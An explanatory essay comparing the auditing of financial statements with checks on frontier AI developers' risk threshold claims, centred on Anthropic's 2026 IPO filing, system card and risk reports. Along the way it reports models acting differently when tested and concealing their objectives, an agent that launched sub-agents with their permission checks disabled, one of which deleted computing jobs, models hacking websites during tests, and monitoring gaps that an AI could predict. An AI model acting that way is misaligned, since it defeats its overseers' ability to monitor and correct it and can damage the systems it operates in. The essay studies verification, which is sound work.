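# Why frontier AI risk claims are harder to verify than audited financial figures

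## What a financial figure claims and what an AI risk claim claims

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. They publish claims about how dangerous their models are, for instance that a new model would give little help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Publicly traded companies publish claims about their revenue, debts and cash. Accountants, courts and regulators have spent more than a century working out how to check these financial claims, while the methods for checking AI risk claims are a few years old.

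Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains both financial figures and AI risk claims. The San Francisco company, which makes the Claude models, filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026, as a company must before it first sells shares to the public. Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.75 billion. The filing also lists risk factors, the things that could go wrong for shareholders. These fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for the rival company SpaceX, according to Ortutay's Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential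 risks to humanity" and that progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion.

### Which parts of the filing an auditor covers

The SEC did not vouch for anything in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic states on the cover that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and the same sentence appears in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing. Independent assurance comes from auditors, and it covers less of the document than a reader might expect.

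Under the Securities Act of 1933, an accountant whose report appears in a registration statement must consent in writing to its use. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two auditor consents among the exhibits, a letter from a former auditor, and a note on a change of accountant just ahead of the financial statements. Two firms appear to have divided the audited years between them. Auditors' reports in this type of filing cover the annual financial statements: balance sheets, statements of income and cash flow, and explanatory notes.

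The audit does not cover the figures that made the headlines. US rules let a company present results for part of a year unaudited. Anthropic's first amendment, of 2 November, brought the accounts up to 30 September, with third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Those statements are unaudited, as Rijo noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). An auditor's report also does not cover business measures outside the financial statements, such as the count of more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. The list of exhibits includes nothing from anyone who had tested the models. Readers of the 93 pages on risk rely on the company's word, and on its legal exposure if that word misleads investors.

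Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that harms to the public appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. Describing such costs is the purpose of a risk factors section. A company has good reason to list too many dangers there, since shareholders may sue over one that it left out. The claims that matter most to public safety are instead reassurances that a particular danger has not arrived yet, and auditors developed their methods to test reassurances.

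### What a financial audit is

A company's management prepares the financial statements and is responsible for them. An independent accounting firm then tests the statements against accounting standards that neither party wrote (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles). For listed companies, the auditor's own work must meet standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the SEC oversees. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud.

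Suppose a balance sheet shows $2 billion of cash at 31 December. That one line carries several assertions, which is the auditors' word for the specific things a figure implies:

- existence: the accounts really held the money on that date;
- completeness: management has left no account out;
- rights: the cash belongs to the company, and not to customers for whom it is holding it;
- valuation: any euros or yen went into the total at the right exchange rate;
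- presentation: cash that the company may not freely spend appears separately.

Each assertion implies a specific test. To test existence, the auditor can write to the bank and have it reply directly to the auditor rather than through the company.

A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably regard it as important. In a balance of $2 billion, an error of $300 million might change many investors' decisions, but an error of $3,000 would not change any. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit. SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, because a small error that turns a loss into a profit can matter a great deal. Auditors can stop once a material misstatement is unlikely to remain, even if they have not found every mistake.

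An audit ends with an opinion, a short signed statement that the financial statements as a whole present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting standards. The auditor gives no separate opinion on individual figures, such as cash. If management refuses to correct a material error, the auditor must qualify the opinion or issue an adverse one. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

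Audited figures can still be wrong. Enron and Lehman Brothers had auditors, and Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, places both companies in a run of scandals from 1973 to 2022 in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Many figures are also much less certain than a cash balance. Anthropic's half-year loss included $72.4 billion of non-cash fair-value charges, which arise when a company revalues items on its books. Anthropic made these revaluations while its shares had no public market price. A figure that depends on judgment about the future, such as a bank's reserve for bad loans, is called an accounting estimate. No third party holds the true number, so the auditor examines the method, the data and the assumptions behind it. AI risk claims are more like the bad-loan reserve than the cash balance, so comparisons with financial figures should consider both.

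### What a threshold claim is

The vocabulary of AI risk claims dates largely from 2023, when Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety tests to levels of capability. Two rival laboratories adopted similar policies within months, according to Gadinis. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These published documents are all safety frameworks. In them, a developer sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability, and commits to certain steps, such as adding safeguards, when a model reaches them. A typical biology threshold is the point at which a model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a weapon capable of causing mass casualties. Other thresholds concern cyberattacks, or AI that speeds up AI research itself.

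When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report that gives the test results and the developer's conclusions. One of those conclusions is the threshold claim, which states that the model has not reached a given threshold. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they present their argument for how large the risk from all their models is.

Anthropic's share offering also contains a threshold claim. In the amendment of 2 November 2026, the company told investors that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This wording implies that the company has not yet met the definition, so it combines a threshold claim about the present with a forecast. As Rijo explains, meeting the definition would bring additional safety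 requirements under the policy. The company therefore has a stake in whether it meets the definition, much as managers have a stake in the profit they report.

### The duty to publish

Developers at first made such claims by choice. For the largest of them, publication is now in part a legal duty.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. Anthropic took in about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 alone. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it defines its thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. The developer chooses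 these thresholds because the state sets none of its own. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, that includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. If the developer fails to follow its own framework, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

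New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it will require large developers to publish a safety framework. They will also have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks. A model is presumed to fall in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties have applied to providers of new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 is one way for providers to show that they comply. A provider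 that signs the code sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. It has to publish at most a summary of these, and only where publication is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and legislators have proposed compulsory audits. But none of these laws yet requires a developer to obtain anything like an audit opinion on a threshold claim before publishing it.

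### Where the two kinds of claim part

A cash balance is the amount of money in an account on a given date. A threshold claim is counterfactual, because it concerns what would happen under conditions that ideally have never occurred. The claim that a model gives a would-be weapon maker little help depends on a comparison between what that person would achieve with the model and what they would achieve with only textbooks and a search engine. Evaluators call the difference uplift. Anthropic's phrase "attributable to AI" requires a similar comparison, between a laboratory's actual pace of research and the pace it would have had without AI. Experiments can estimate the pace without AI, but there is no record of it to check, whereas a bank can confirm a cash balance.

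The result also depends on the testers' effort, whereas a bank gives an auditor the same balance however hard the auditor tries. A model's score rises with better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts and further training, which evaluators call elicitation. A half-hearted attempt yields a low score that looks just like a harmless model's. Gadinis points out that Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test. In a passage that Nolan quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (roughly, how far they pursue the aims their makers intended) "may decline as a result". Auditors face deceit too, from managers who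 forge bank statements, but they can ask the bank for the genuine record, and no such record exists of what a model can do.

Later events can also show whether a financial figure was right. A company that reported $2 billion it did not have will sooner or later fail to pay somebody. Even a reserve for bad loans, which is a guess when management makes it, can be compared with the actual losses within a few years, once the borrowers have repaid or defaulted. Events rarely settle threshold claims this clearly. If nobody builds a weapon with the model, the claim may have been true, the safeguards may have held, or no one with the will and the skill may have tried. If somebody does, investigators still have to establish whether the attacker could have managed without the model, and by then the developer will probably have replaced it. It would also be unwise to wait for losses to test the claim.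 Anthropic warns investors, in another passage that Nolan quotes, that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

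## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Anyone checking a claim has to settle what it asserts before looking for evidence. For a line in a balance sheet, accountants have done most of this in advance. For example, if a company reports that "cash was $5.0 million on 31 December", US accounting standards define what counts as cash and which short-term investments the company may add to it (broadly, those that mature within three months of purchase). The date excludes a transfer that arrived on 2 January. Because the figure is rounded to one decimal place, the actual total can be anywhere from $4.95 million to $5.05 million. The auditor can confirm the balances with the banks, adjust for payments still in transit, and check whether the total falls in that range. A second auditor who repeated the work should get the same answer.

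The claim that "the model does not give significant uplift to a novice seeking a biological weapon" is less definite than it looks. Two competent evaluators could test it honestly and reach opposite answers because they defined its terms differently.

### Filling in the biology claim

Even the term "the model" is ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block dangerous biology requests, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. Anthropic ran much of the biology testing on an earlier snapshot, whose harmlessness safeguards it had removed because refusals would have lowered the scores. The company suspects that this snapshot had somewhat worse scientific judgment than the finished model. A claim about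 uplift could be true of Fable as the public uses it but false of the same weights if someone stole them.

The claim should also describe the novice, because a school leaver and a chemistry graduate would get different results, and so would the same person with a free afternoon and with a year. Success could mean writing a plausible plan, completing one step in a laboratory, or producing and releasing a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, noted in its *Issue Brief* (2025) that information alone may not be enough to produce and release a weapon, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

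The measured increase in risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose that 2% of novices would succeed with the internet of 2021, 10% with the AI models already on sale, and 12% with the new model. The new model multiplies their chances by six compared with the 2021 internet, but only by 1.2 compared with the models already on sale. If every developer measures from its rivals' latest products, each release can look harmless while the total danger keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this "shifting goalpost" and sees some use in fixing the baseline to a particular year, but it doubts that a fixed baseline would stay useful for long and calls the choice an open question.

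The hardest word to define is "significant". According to the Forum, developers' biology thresholds all describe the amount of uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and leave each developer to judge how much that is. The Forum concedes that this makes results harder to compare between companies, and suggests that the industry might agree on a meaning. Materiality in auditing also requires judgment, but auditors apply it to errors already expressed in dollars, and regulators and courts have decided many cases on where the line falls. Uplift has no agreed unit. For example, raising the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 is a fivefold increase but adds fewer than one success per thousand attempts, while raising it from 20% to 30% is only a 1.5-fold increase but adds a hundred.

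A testable version of the claim might read: "People with a science degree but no laboratory experience, given access to this version of the model for eight weeks with its safeguards off, are less than twice as likely to complete a stated set of laboratory tasks as similar people who have only the internet." An experiment could disprove this claim. But it is much narrower than the original, and a developer would still have to justify the choice of tasks, the eight weeks and the factor of two.

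### How three developers word it

Published thresholds specify only some of these details. The table compares the current wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025.

| Developer | User | Amount of help | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "significantly help" | None stated | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
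| OpenAI, May 2025 | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | "Low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist" | None stated | A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event |

Because OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, its threshold counts nearly all the help that chatbots have given since. The same model could therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold but not that of a company that compares it with whatever is available now, as Amazon's wording did. Anthropic's wording was more specific in 2025 than in its July 2026 policy. The 2025 version described an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialized expertise, and compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. The equivalent entry in the 2026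 policy gives no time limit or baseline year.

Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons more fully than its threshold for novices. A model crosses the novel weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that "small number" could mean hundreds, that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator could build a test from these definitions. The threshold for novices, whom developers worry about most often, has no such footnotes.

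Even with perfect definitions, it would be hard to tell from the evidence whether a model has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of test together, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results shows that a model has reached one. By contrast, an auditor who finds that the bank holds $3 million where the company reported $5 million can readily conclude that the reported figure is wrong.

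### Turning uplift into a measurement

Nobody can observe the same novice both with and without the model, because a person can attempt a project for the first time only once. Medical researchers face the same problem with drugs and solve it with randomized trials. They assign people to two groups by chance, so that the groups are alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, and treat only one group. Any difference in results too large to be luck must come from the treatment.

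*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They registered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks, in advance. The people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in.

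In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results from the trial lean toward a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked, more of its members got through. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they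 had not planned it before the trial. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

Whether this amounts to "no significant uplift" depends on how large an uplift counts as significant, and none of the three developers has published that number. The trial is strong evidence that these models did not provide a tenfold uplift on these tasks, but it cannot rule out a doubling. A larger trial could, but by the standard formula it would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. An auditor who is unsure about a figure can also enlarge the sample, usually by checking more invoices, whereas enlarging this trial would mean supervising several hundred beginners in a laboratory for two months.

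The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. By September 2026 Anthropic alone had released several stronger models, to which the result does not transfer. Participants in the AI group also struggled to get accurate answers on the harder tasks, and people might have done better with more practice, or with the year that Anthropic once gave its hypothetical attacker. Trials on a computer are easier to arrange and can cover more tasks with fewer people, but they cannot show whether anyone could physically carry out the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, tested 57 biology novices on questions and programming tasks.

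### Tests of the model alone

For most releases, developers rely largely on proxy tests, which measure something easier to observe than uplift, on the assumption that the two are correlated. A typical test, which requires no novices or laboratory, asks the model a fixed set of expert-level virology questions and compares its score with that of human specialists.

If a model cannot answer the questions on such a test, it probably cannot guide a beginner through the work either, so the developer has decent grounds for a threshold claim. A high score is much less informative. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on biology benchmarks, yet those models produced no clear increase in completed work. Once models pass the mark, the test can neither show that they are dangerous nor support the claim that they are not. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so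 near the top that it no longer separates them.

Anthropic's biology tests for known weapons have largely reached this point. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology questions, where human experts averaged 22%. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. The company plans to retire a third test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in reality.

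Anthropic's conclusion about known weapons varies within the system card. In the summary, it judges that the model has the capability and could "meaningfully help" someone make a known weapon. Later, it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and as a precaution treats this one as having passed. After the test results, it concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold. Someone checking the claim would have to ask which of these is Anthropic's actual position. Anthropic applies the safeguards in every case, which is a prudent way to deal with a test that has stopped working, much like recording a doubtful debt as a loss. But the reassurance now depends on whether the safeguards work, and checking that requires different evidence.

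Anthropic still claims that Mythos 5.1 has not reached the threshold for novel weapons. In June, it said the same conclusion about Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models. The evidence is largely expert opinion. Specialists worked with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could supply). Of three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Biology experts gave a median of 2. None gave a 4, which Anthropic cites in support of its claim, along with the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment.

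In a less reassuring exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists with the model largely closed the gap, though it thinks specialists kept a modest edge. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise did not test this.

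### The automated research threshold

Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses numbers to define its threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

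Anthropic gives a worked example of what it means for the pace of progress to double. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years then yield a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if developers make that 81-fold gain in one year. The new pace must be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

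This wording took several attempts. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by less. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of progress. In May, a few weeks before releasing Mythos 5, it revised the threshold for novel weapons. A company that changes an accounting method must normally justify the change and recalculate earlier years so that investors can compare results over time, but no rule requires an AI developer to re-score its older models when it rewords a threshold.

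In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a model crossed a line in a way that seemed harmless, thezvi expects the developer to move the line or find a reason to ignore it. thezvi also expects a developer to act on an obvious danger that its rules had missed, and accepts that rules must sometimes change. These habits are reasonable in a safety team, but they make it harder for an outsider to hold the company to what it wrote.

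Anthropic's confidence that it remains below the threshold has fallen during 2026. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and described its best model as far from able to automate the work, but noted that its assessment methods were saturating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explained in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion.

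In its next Risk Report, of 14 August, Anthropic still concluded that it had not reached the threshold but added that "we are less confident in this assessment", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It was less confident because its most concrete task tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of a possible acceleration, and it repeated both reasons in the September system card. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of the task tests, so Anthropic did not run them for Mythos 5.1.

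By Anthropic's account, its most important evidence is its staff's daily experience of the model, which still states guesses as facts and fails to verify important claims. Anthropic also has a newer test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. According to thezvi, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. The 85% figure is an estimate, because no such model exists to test.

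The remaining evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks, which Anthropic checks for a bend in the trend. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% confidence interval from 158 to 169. thezvi estimates that 1.5 points represent about a month of progress, so the interval spans about seven months. A doubling could therefore be well under way before the index clearly showed it. Anthropic also tracks how much AI speeds up its research, but it has redacted many of those figures from the public report. Less than three months after the August report, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the definition.

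### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

A shared definition can help investors challenge a company's statement in court. In one securities case, investors sued General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise, alleging that the companies had overstated how autonomous Cruise's vehicles were. The court held that investors could base a claim on the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", because a published standard defines the term, but not on "fully driverless".

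The standard comes from SAE International, an engineering association. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within stated conditions, such as certain streets or weather, and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails, without relying on a person to take over. Investors can compare the cars' record with that description. "Fully driverless" could mean the same thing, or only that nobody is behind the wheel.

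The most precisely defined AI thresholds are the amounts of computing power in statutes, such as California's 10²⁶ operations. Developers can count operations, but as the Frontier Model Forum notes, computing power is an imperfect guide to risk. No capability threshold is defined as well as Level 4. Anthropic's automated research threshold comes closest. It depends on whether AI could replace the company's researchers, much as the SAE's levels depend on who does the driving. But Anthropic wrote the definition, can revise it, and holds most of the evidence, whereas the SAE's definition is the same for every carmaker. The biology thresholds are vaguer, closer to "fully driverless". The Cruise ruling may give developers a reason to keep them vague, because investors can more easily sue over a false claim when the company has adopted a precise public definition.

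## Tracing the claim to records

Once an auditor knows what a cash figure means, they look for the records behind it. Companies keep these records using double-entry bookkeeping, which helps auditors find errors because an error in one place usually causes a mismatch somewhere else.

### One sale through the books

Suppose a company sells $50,000 of machine parts on credit. It ships the parts and sends an invoice on 12 December, and the customer pays on 9 January. The bookkeeper records the sale and then the payment, each as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. Debits increase assets, such as cash, and reduce revenue, while credits do the opposite.

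| Date | Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Company ships the parts and sends the invoice | Receivables, $50,000 | Revenue, $50,000 |
| 9 January | Customer's payment reaches the bank | Cash, $50,000 | Receivables, $50,000 |

At the end of December, the company has $50,000 of revenue and a $50,000 receivable (money a customer owes). In January, the receivable falls to zero and cash rises by $50,000.

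If the bookkeeper types $5,000 instead of $50,000 on one side of the December entry, debits and credits differ by $45,000, and most accounting software will reject the entry. If the bookkeeper makes the same mistake on both sides, the ledger balances, but the customer will appear to have overpaid by $45,000 when the January payment is recorded. The customer's own books will also show a $50,000 purchase.

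An invented sale is harder to catch. A manager who makes up a $50,000 invoice can enter it correctly on both sides of the ledger. But no customer pays, and eventually somebody asks about the overdue invoice. To clear it, the manager has to record a payment that never arrived, and the ledger then shows $50,000 more cash than the bank holds. Each false entry requires another, until the false amount is in an account that someone outside the company also keeps records of.

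### Four tests of a cash balance

Suppose the company's ledger shows $5,000,000 in the bank on 31 December, while the bank's statement shows $5,140,000. A reconciliation explains the difference item by item. The company made payments of $200,000 on 30 December that had not cleared by the 31st, and it recorded a deposit of $60,000 on 31 December that reached the account on 2 January. Subtracting the payments from the bank's figure and adding the deposit gives $5,000,000. The auditor then checks that both items did clear in January. The auditor should investigate even a small unexplained remainder, because two large errors in opposite directions can nearly cancel out.

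A reconciliation relies on the bank statement, which a dishonest company can forge. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. Auditors therefore use a second test, confirmation, in which they write directly to the bank.

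The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the rules for confirmation in audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The PCAOB (2023) replaced the previous version partly because business practice and means of communication had changed. It also added a requirement that auditors confirm cash held by third parties or otherwise obtain relevant and reliable evidence of it. The rules for receivables are looser because customers often ignore an auditor's letter. If neither confirmation nor direct access to a customer's records is feasible, the auditor can use less direct outside evidence. Thomson Reuters gives two of the PCAOB's examples: bank statements that show the deposits, and a carrier's documents for the goods.

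In the third test, vouching, the auditor works back from an entry in the ledger to the documents behind it, such as the customer's order and the delivery receipt. This catches invented entries. To catch missing ones, the auditor starts from a delivery receipt and looks for the entry. The fourth test, cutoff, checks that each entry is recorded in the right period. The December accounts should include the sale of machine parts, which left on 12 December, but not the cash, which arrived on 9 January. A company short of cash might count the January payment in December, which the auditor can detect from the January bank statement.

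The German payments company Wirecard reported about €1.9 billion, roughly a quarter of its balance sheet, in accounts that trustees supposedly held for it at Asian banks. EY, its auditor, approved its financial statements for the years up to 2018. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there. That month, two banks in the Philippines, where the money had supposedly moved, disowned the documents that showed it. EY refused to sign the 2019 financial statements. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. Munich prosecutors later charged executives with inventing much of the Asian business said to have earned the money.

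A company that invents both its sales and the cash from them can produce a ledger that balances. A balanced ledger therefore proves little until an outside party confirms at least one of the balances directly, rather than through the company's own intermediary.

### Which AI claims have records

Frontier developers have no equivalent of a general ledger for risk, but their computers record many of the things they make claims about. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own safety framework. It found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. A reviewer could check the first finding against dated files and the second against test scripts. Anthropic also believed there was a low risk that it had seriously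 underestimated its models, but a reviewer could not confirm or refute that judgment from files.

The table lists claims of the kind that records can settle, together with anyone outside the company who might hold a second record.

| Claim | Developer's record | Possible outside record |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 58% on a test | Prompts, answers and grades | Results of an evaluator who repeats the test |
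| The tested version is the released one | Digital fingerprint of the weights | Seldom any |
| The safeguards were on | Settings, and counts of exchanges served and screened | A vendor's or customer's count of exchanges sent |
| Monitors read a stated share of traffic | Counts of exchanges served and read | A computing provider's record of total use |
| A stated number of incidents occurred | Transcripts and network logs | Logs of a testing contractor or a damaged website |

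Test scores are the easiest to trace. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how AI agents answer questions, comes with a "claim ledger" that links every number in the paper to a line in a frozen file. A reader can trace a percentage to that line much as an auditor traces a recorded amount to an invoice. But the files come from the same project as the numbers, and the author acknowledges that independent human checking of the paper is only partial.

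It is harder to establish which model produced the scores. Anthropic ran much of its September biology testing on an earlier snapshot, so even an accurate log could describe a different model from the one on sale. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a possible remedy in which an auditor would test the model inside secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that protect a program from tampering. The enclaves would then issue a certificate identifying the exact system tested, including its output filters. The certificate would go in a public registry, so customers could check that the system answering them matched it. If this worked, the certificate would serve a similar purpose to the bank's confirmation letter, but in 2024 the method was still an open research problem.

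Claims about monitoring coverage depend on counts. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) tabulates how much of the company's internal AI use its automated monitors read. One monitor reads all outputs that involve extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Another, which also reads the prompts, samples 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the sampling is random, a harmful act in that other traffic that takes one exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. An act spread over 100 exchanges has about an 18% chance of having at least one of them sampled.

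Auditors take samples too, and a low sampling rate can be enough if the list they draw from is complete, but Anthropic's list of agent use is incomplete. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, the monitoring misses some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could predict. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with automated monitoring. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

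An incident count can also be accurate for the records a company searched and still be incomplete. Anthropic reported three cases, in 141,006 test runs, of its models hacking real websites. As thezvi notes, it discovered them only in a retrospective review after similar events at OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that a scan of some 481 million transcripts identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which models reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, an AI security company, had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, and asked about the test environments' network logs. These logs are a second record of the same events, so someone could match them to the transcripts as an auditor matches a ledger to a bank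 statement. Any connection that appeared in only one would need explaining.

These records document test results, and the model's capability has to be inferred from them. A log can show that Mythos 5.1 answered 58% of the virology questions correctly, along with the prompts and the date, and a second person can recount the answers. Anthropic's threshold claim, that the model cannot replace a scarce weapons specialist, is an inference from such results, so an auditor could verify every number in the system card and still have no opinion on the claim.

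### How many published claims a reader can check

Two studies from 2026 counted how many AI developers' claims come with enough evidence to check them. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released with each claim. On a six-field rubric, 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was not fully described, or the reader had no access to the materials used in the test.

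In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated how well 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment were supported, using a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards (short descriptions that accompany a model) on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one, and from 24 reports by HELM, a testing project at Stanford University. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the least support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

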